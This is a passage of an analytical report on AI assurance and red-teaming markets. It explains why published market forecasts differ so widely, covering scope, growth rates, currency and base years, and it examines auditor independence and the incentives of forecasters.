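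The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or the harms that affect people most, and could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The group says the scope of New York's law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. SB 813 could raise a similar problem: if an audit helps a company defend itself in court, the company has a reason to choose the auditor most likely to approve its AI system, and the market could grow without making anyone safer.

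The effect of audit laws depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the AI companies they examine. The Illinois act bans fees tied to the result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. *Null Compliance* cites a precedent from pollution control, where researchers found false data from both regulated firms and outside auditors.

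Some developers accept that this is a problem. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic has called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has an interest in showing that the idea has support. Brundage has also suggested pooled funding, but neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 requires it.

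## Why the estimates differ

Juniper Ventures forecasts a market of $276 billion in 2030, about 45 times the $6.17 billion in revenue that The Business Research Company expects from AI red-teaming services that year. The forecasts differ because they start from different market sizes and assume different growth rates.

### Splitting the 45-fold gap

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways quote Juniper's values for only two years, $1.6 billion in 2023 and $276 billion in 2030. A value for 2025 is therefore an interpolation, which here assumes the same growth rate every year:

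1.6 × (276 ÷ 1.6)^(2/7) = $7.0 billion

Juniper puts the market at $7.0 billion in 2025, four times The Business Research Company's $1.75 billion. Juniper forecasts 39-fold growth over the next five years and The Business Research Company 3.5-fold, a difference of a factor of about 11. Together, these differences make Juniper's 2030 forecast about 45 times as large, and growth accounts for more of the gap than the starting figures do. At The Business Research Company's growth rate, Juniper's $7.0 billion would reach only $25 billion by 2030.

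The split depends on the year chosen for the comparison, because the two paths move apart so quickly.

| Year compared | Juniper | The Business Research Company | Gap in that year | Gap from later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion (derived) | 1.5 times | 30 times |
| 2025 | $7.0 billion (interpolated) | $1.75 billion | 4 times | 11 times |
| 2026 | $14.5 billion (interpolated) | $2.26 billion | 6.4 times | 7 times |

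The totals for 2023 are similar but cover very different things. Juniper's includes chip security, watermarks and alignment tools as well as testing. If auditing tools made up a fifth of Juniper's total, they brought in $320 million, less than a third of what The Business Research Company's growth rate implies for red-teaming services alone. Juniper's forecast for 2030 is by far the larger, but its 2023 figure for testing may therefore have been the smaller.

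The next table starts from $1.75 billion in 2025 and changes only the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Market in 2030 | A forecast with similar growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.4 billion | P&S Intelligence, AI testing |
| 30% | $6.5 billion | MarketsandMarkets, AI TRiSM |
| 60% | $18 billion | Gartner, securing AI in 2028 |
| 109% | $69 billion | Juniper, AI assurance technology |

The starting value matters just as much. P&S Intelligence's figures imply a market of about $210 million for all AI testing services in 2025. That market would reach $0.5 billion in 2030 if it grew 20% a year, and $2.2 billion if it grew 60% a year. Defensible choices of starting value and growth rate can therefore produce estimates anywhere from $0.5 billion to $18 billion.

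PitchBook (2024) forecast a growth rate close to Juniper's. It expected spending on applications of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to grow by 119.7% a year from $1.5 billion in 2023, an 11-fold increase by 2026, when the forecast ended. Juniper's forecast runs for seven years, so a similar rate produces a 173-fold increase.

Some published growth rates don't match the sales figures published with them. Global Insight Services' *AI Safety Tools Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035* forecasts that sales will rise from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $11.5 billion in 2035, at 11.5% a year. Those figures imply growth of 10.6% a year, and at 11.5%, sales would reach $12.5 billion in 2035. The rate and the final sales figure have the same digits, so one may be a copying error.

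### Small differences multiply

Estimates can differ because publishers count different services or suppliers, treat in-house and donated work differently, measure different quantities, use different base years or currencies, assume different growth rates, or have different interests. No single comparison can isolate the effect of a publisher's interests. For the other causes, each row below compares two figures from the same publisher or example, so that only one thing changes as far as possible.

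| Cause | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Gartner's 2026 figures for AI application security ($508 million) and all of securing AI ($2.84 billion) | 5.6 |
| Suppliers | GVA of Britain's specialised assurance firms (£0.36 billion) and of all 524 suppliers (£1.01 billion) | 2.8 |
| In-house work | Banks' payments to the imaginary Calder Testing (£2.0 million) and their total spending, own staff included (£3.5 million) | 1.75 |
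| Quantity measured | GVA (£11.8 billion) and revenue (£23.9 billion) of the British AI sector in 2024 | 2.0 |
| Currency | A value in pounds and the same value in dollars | 1.3 |
| Growth | Two official projections for British AI assurance in 2035 (£6.53 billion and £18.8 billion) | 2.9 |

Each of these ratios is below six, but together they multiply to about 200. Two analysts who made opposite choices on every row could estimate the same market at $100 million and $20 billion. In practice, some of the differences cancel out, and the causes overlap because counting more services usually means counting more suppliers.

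Getting the base year wrong by one year changes The Business Research Company's figures by less than a third, about as much as confusing pounds with dollars, but it more than doubles the figure in Juniper's forecast.

Measuring a different quantity can change an estimate by far more than the table shows. McKinsey's figures for potential demand and sales, for example, differ by a factor of 100.

Counting donated work hardly changes the worldwide totals. METR's grant of about $17 million equals 1% of The Business Research Company's $1.75 billion estimate. Donated work makes a large difference to estimates for frontier developers alone, because the grant is larger than the $10 million that deeper yearly audits of ten developers might bring in. Counting in-house work can change even a worldwide total. If OpenAI does spend over $200 million a year on monitoring its own systems, that would add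 more than 11% to the $1.75 billion.

### Different services under similar names

Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* puts "AI security" at $60 billion by 2030, more than seven times Dell'Oro's forecast for AI systems security. Morningstar's category includes automation, identity checks for AI agents and protection for cloud systems, so it probably covers a lot of AI used for cybersecurity.

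GII Korea's *Generative AI Cybersecurity Market* values its market at $8.65 billion in 2025, five to six times the spending that Gartner's figures imply for that year. The total explicitly includes both software that protects generative AI and security software that uses it, such as tools for detecting intruders.

A market estimate depends on whether it includes companies that use AI in security products or only those that secure AI. Firm counts give a sense of how much this choice matters. When Perspective Economics looked for companies that secure AI, 268 on its shortlist had readable websites. Of these, 108 clearly secured AI systems, while 147 mainly used AI in ordinary security products. Counting both groups would give 255 firms, 2.4 times as many as counting only the first.

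A publisher's estimate for a broad category can be smaller than its estimate for a narrower one that seems to belong inside it. Technavio's forecast for AI TRiSM implies sales of about $2.4 billion in 2025, while its forecast for red teaming alone implies $3.2 billion.

The Business Research Company's forecasts have the same problem, but it appears later. The company values TRiSM at $2.91 billion in 2025 and $5.44 billion in 2029, and its definition includes "AI quality assurance and testing" as well as secure computing hardware. It values red-teaming services at $1.75 billion and $4.80 billion in the same years. If red teaming is part of TRiSM, sales of everything else in the category would fall from $1.16 billion to $0.64 billion while the category as a whole nearly doubled. At the growth rates the company gives, red teaming would be larger than the whole category by 2031. The company may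 define the two categories so that they barely overlap, but then readers can't use one estimate to check the other.

Adding categories together is no more reliable, because they can overlap. *Global Ai-Model Risk Management Market 2026-2030* forecasts that sales will grow by $6.43 billion in five years, at 15.1% a year, which implies sales of about $6.3 billion in 2025. Adding The Business Research Company's TRiSM figure and Global Insight Services' figure for safety tools brings the total to $13.4 billion, but a single bias test of a bank's chatbot could be counted in all three markets.

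### Suppliers that do other work

Little is known about how much companies with several lines of business earn from securing AI. In the British count of 66 firms that secure AI, Perspective Economics estimates that the 14 specialists have revenue of £68.6 million and 277 staff. All 66 firms employ more than 163,000 people, about 9,740 of them in cybersecurity, but the researchers say they cannot tell from the available data how many secure AI.

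Average revenue in British cybersecurity is about £196,000 per employee. At that rate, if all 9,740 employees worked on securing AI, they would bring in about £1.9 billion, 28 times the specialists' revenue. The true total must be between those two figures, and a researcher could justify almost any number in that range by changing the assumed share of staff time spent on securing AI.

The UK government's study of the whole AI sector has to assume how much of each company's revenue comes from AI. For companies that mainly sell AI, it counts all revenue. For diversified companies, it uses websites to estimate the share of employees who work on AI and counts the same share of revenue. Most of the growth it reports depends on this estimate, because diversified companies supplied 96% of the £9.7 billion increase in AI revenue in 2024. Revenue at dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%.

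The study also added 165 large companies that year, partly because they had begun offering AI services and partly because they mentioned AI more often when describing their products. A company that relabels an existing product can therefore increase the measured size of the market without selling anything new. The researchers tried to limit this with stricter criteria than before.

Top-down estimates have a similar problem because estimates of the larger market they start with also vary. ABI Research (2024) forecast $98 billion in AI software sales for 2024. DSIT cites a figure of $184 billion for the global AI industry that year. PitchBook's total for 2023, which includes chips and autonomous machines, was $262.5 billion. An analyst who assumed that testing accounts for 1% of spending would get $1.0 billion, $1.8 billion or $2.6 billion, depending on the total used. Forecasts of the larger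 market are no more certain. S&P Global says its $103 billion forecast for generative AI software in 2029 seems "out of sync" with studies suggesting that AI will need trillions of dollars in annual revenue.

### Britain against the world

DSIT put the gross value added (GVA) of British AI assurance at £1.01 billion, or about $1.3 billion. The Business Research Company put worldwide sales of AI red-teaming services at $1.36 billion in 2024, and Juniper put worldwide sales of AI assurance technology at $1.6 billion in 2023. Taken at face value, these figures make British output almost as large as worldwide sales.

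Converting GVA to revenue makes the comparison worse, because revenue is always larger. If the British firms generate 60p of GVA per £1 of revenue, as large British AI companies do, their sales would be $2.2 billion. At the 2024 ratio for the whole AI sector, about 49p, their sales would be $2.7 billion. These totals are 1.4 to 1.7 times Juniper's figure for the whole world. Exports can't explain this, because a world total already includes them. If all three figures are roughly right, they must cover different things.

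A worldwide estimate for red teaming could plausibly be smaller than the British estimate for assurance, because red teaming is only one kind of assurance. Juniper's total is harder to reconcile with the British one, because it is smaller despite covering the whole world and a broader category. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare Juniper's definition with DSIT's published list of assurance techniques and call Juniper's "a far larger bucket".

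The British count must therefore include a lot of work that Juniper left out, probably consulting, training and AI developers' checks on their own products. Removing the developers, diversified firms and in-house adopters leaves the 84 specialised companies, whose revenue might be about $780 million. That is still almost half of Juniper's world total, although Britain's share of the cybersecurity market was 8.5%. Either Britain had a much larger share of AI assurance than of cybersecurity, or Juniper's starting value was too low, or DSIT defined specialists too broadly.

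The conflict disappears under a narrower definition. The 14 British specialists in securing AI have revenue of about $89 million, under 6% of Juniper's world total. Based on the same ministry's research, Britain's share of the world market therefore ranges from 6% to 170%, depending on the definition.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

The main forecasts for AI testing run to 2029 or later, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. Older forecasts provide some guidance, but most of the evidence is about related subjects.

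According to Computerworld, Gartner conducted an internal study in 1997 of 400 planning assumptions that its analysts had made in 1992, and judged 71% of them accurate. The share judged accurate ranged from 68% for business applications to 73% for platforms and operating systems. However, Gartner was assessing its own work, and a planning assumption can be much vaguer than a market size estimate. Computerworld points out that forecasters can be right every time by "stating the obvious".

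*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored 81 old predictions and found an average accuracy of 0.76, where 1 is fully correct. Predictions about sensors and information processing seemed more accurate than others, perhaps because computing power and costs followed steady trends for decades. These predictions were about what machines would be able to do, while forecasting sales also requires guessing how many customers will pay for testing, at what price, and whether they will do it themselves.

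Sales forecasts can change quickly. BetaNews' *You can't trust IDC's 2016 tablet forecast, or any other* followed the research firm IDC's forecasts of tablet shipments through 2012. IDC expected shipments in 2016 to reach 221.1 million in its June forecast, 261.4 million in September and 282.7 million in its next forecast, which was 42.6% above the March figure. IDC had also underestimated near-term shipments. In September 2011 it raised its forecast for that year from 53.5 million to 62.5 million, but manufacturers shipped 70.9 million. IDC was counting physical devices from well-known manufacturers, which is far easier than estimating how much of a consultancy's income comes from testing AI.

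Forecasts for young markets can be too low as well as too high, but stock analysts show a more consistent bias. *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts (2014)* found that their median forecasts of company growth were too optimistic in every size group. The typical error was negligible for the smallest companies and 13% for the largest. This does not support the idea that optimism is always worst for small, fast-growing businesses, but forecasting one company's growth is very different from forecasting a market that barely exists.

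### Who benefits from a large number

Gartner sells forecasts to both suppliers and buyers of technology, and presents this as an advantage because contact with 12,000 organisations lets its analysts see supply and demand together. Suppliers usually prefer a large forecast, which helps them raise money and win internal budgets, while buyers gain nothing from exaggeration. Having both as customers may somewhat restrain a publisher from inflating its forecasts.

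Gartner says clients use its forecasts to check their own. If suppliers adjust their plans to match a published forecast, and analysts then interview those suppliers for the next one, the two forecasts can agree even if both are wrong.

Influencer Relations' *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken* is harsher. It argues that most analyst firms rely on what buyers expect to spend, which it compares to predictions of "how often I will go to the gym next month", and that some also listen to optimistic suppliers behind the scenes. It quotes a former Gartner employee who reviewed a forecast that analysts had lowered for the "umpteenth consecutive quarter" and suggested not admitting it. One person's memory cannot show how common such behaviour is, and Influencer Relations had something to promote too, since it was advertising a webinar on the subject.

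Government data offer some support for the point about expectations. In the UK government's 2023 survey, 52% of AI businesses expected their revenue to grow by at least half within a year. Revenue at dedicated AI companies then rose by 9% in 2024. Many small companies could have grown as much as they expected without much effect on the total, because large companies account for most of it, and diversified companies grew much faster. Even so, a forecast based on the survey would have been far too high for the dedicated companies.

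Gartner has defended its methods, telling Tech Monitor that its analysts' work goes through "rigorous" peer review and that they use documented criteria when reviewing products and suppliers. Peer reviewers can catch bad arithmetic and weak reasoning, but they can't fill in sales figures that companies keep secret.

A financial interest in the market doesn't always lead to a higher estimate. Juniper invests in AI assurance and published the largest forecast. But Dell'Oro, which would presumably also sell more reports about a large market, put current sales at virtually zero. A forecast of growth from nothing to $8 billion also attracts attention, so a low starting value doesn't show that a firm is neutral.

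Publicity probably matters more than deliberate exaggeration. Gartner announced its forecast for securing AI in a press release that also advertised a conference. People who want investment or public money then repeat the number that suits them best. The biggest forecasts would therefore spread most widely even if every analyst were honest.

### Whether wide ranges are normal

Differences this wide may be normal for a young market. Frontier Economics, which produced DSIT's estimate for AI assurance, had the same difficulty with data assurance. Its report *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* explains that a distinct market is hard to identify when firms in many traditional sectors have added the service to their existing business. It may therefore be unreasonable to expect a precise figure for AI testing.

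Early forecasts for insurance against cyberattacks show how wide a normal range might be. In the early 2000s, the Insurance Information Institute expected yearly premiums of $2.5 billion by 2005. eWeek's *Insuring Security* reported that Vincent Oliva, a Gartner analyst, thought $1 billion more likely because customers found the policies expensive. Estimates of the market's size at the time also varied. eWeek reported that insurers had sold only about $100 million of cover so far, while Armstrong cited an estimate of $100 million to $200 million. Although the forecasts required growth of five to 25 times within a few years, making them as bold as many of today's, they differed by a factor of only 2.5.

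Cyber insurance was easier to measure than AI testing, because it was a recognisable product and insurers record their premiums. But forecasts for AI TRiSM, a much vaguer category, are even closer together. Extending or shortening each publisher's forecast to 2030 at its own growth rate gives these results:

| Publisher | AI TRiSM in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Market.us | $5.4 billion |
| The Business Research Company | $6.4 billion |
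| Grand View Research | $7.4 billion |
| Technavio | $7.9 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets | $8.9 billion |

The highest estimate is 1.7 times the lowest, though this may understate the uncertainty if the estimates are not independent. Estimates for markets with the same name can also differ widely, as the eightfold gap for evaluation tools in 2025 shows. But the cyber insurance and TRiSM forecasts suggest that ordinary disagreement about a young market's future makes forecasts differ by a factor of two or three. The gap here is 45-fold because the forecasts cover different things, one service and five areas of technology, and assume different growth rates, 29% and 109% a year.

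Wide ranges are normal in a new industry, so the estimates are easiest to defend when their publishers admit uncertainty. DSIT gave unmet British demand as a range, and Perspective Economics told readers to treat its counts as indicative. DIResearch gave figures to the nearest $10,000, which hides how wide the range is.

### Questions to ask about a market figure

- Would a red-team test of a bank's chatbot count, and what else would?
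- Which suppliers does the figure include, and how much of a diversified company's revenue?
- Does it count companies' own testers, free computing credits or grants?
- Is it revenue, customers' spending, GVA or potential demand?
- To which year and currency does the starting value belong, and did anyone measure it?
- How large would the final forecast be at half the growth rate?
- Is the market smaller than the larger market it belongs to?
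- Who first published the figure, and who gains if people believe it?
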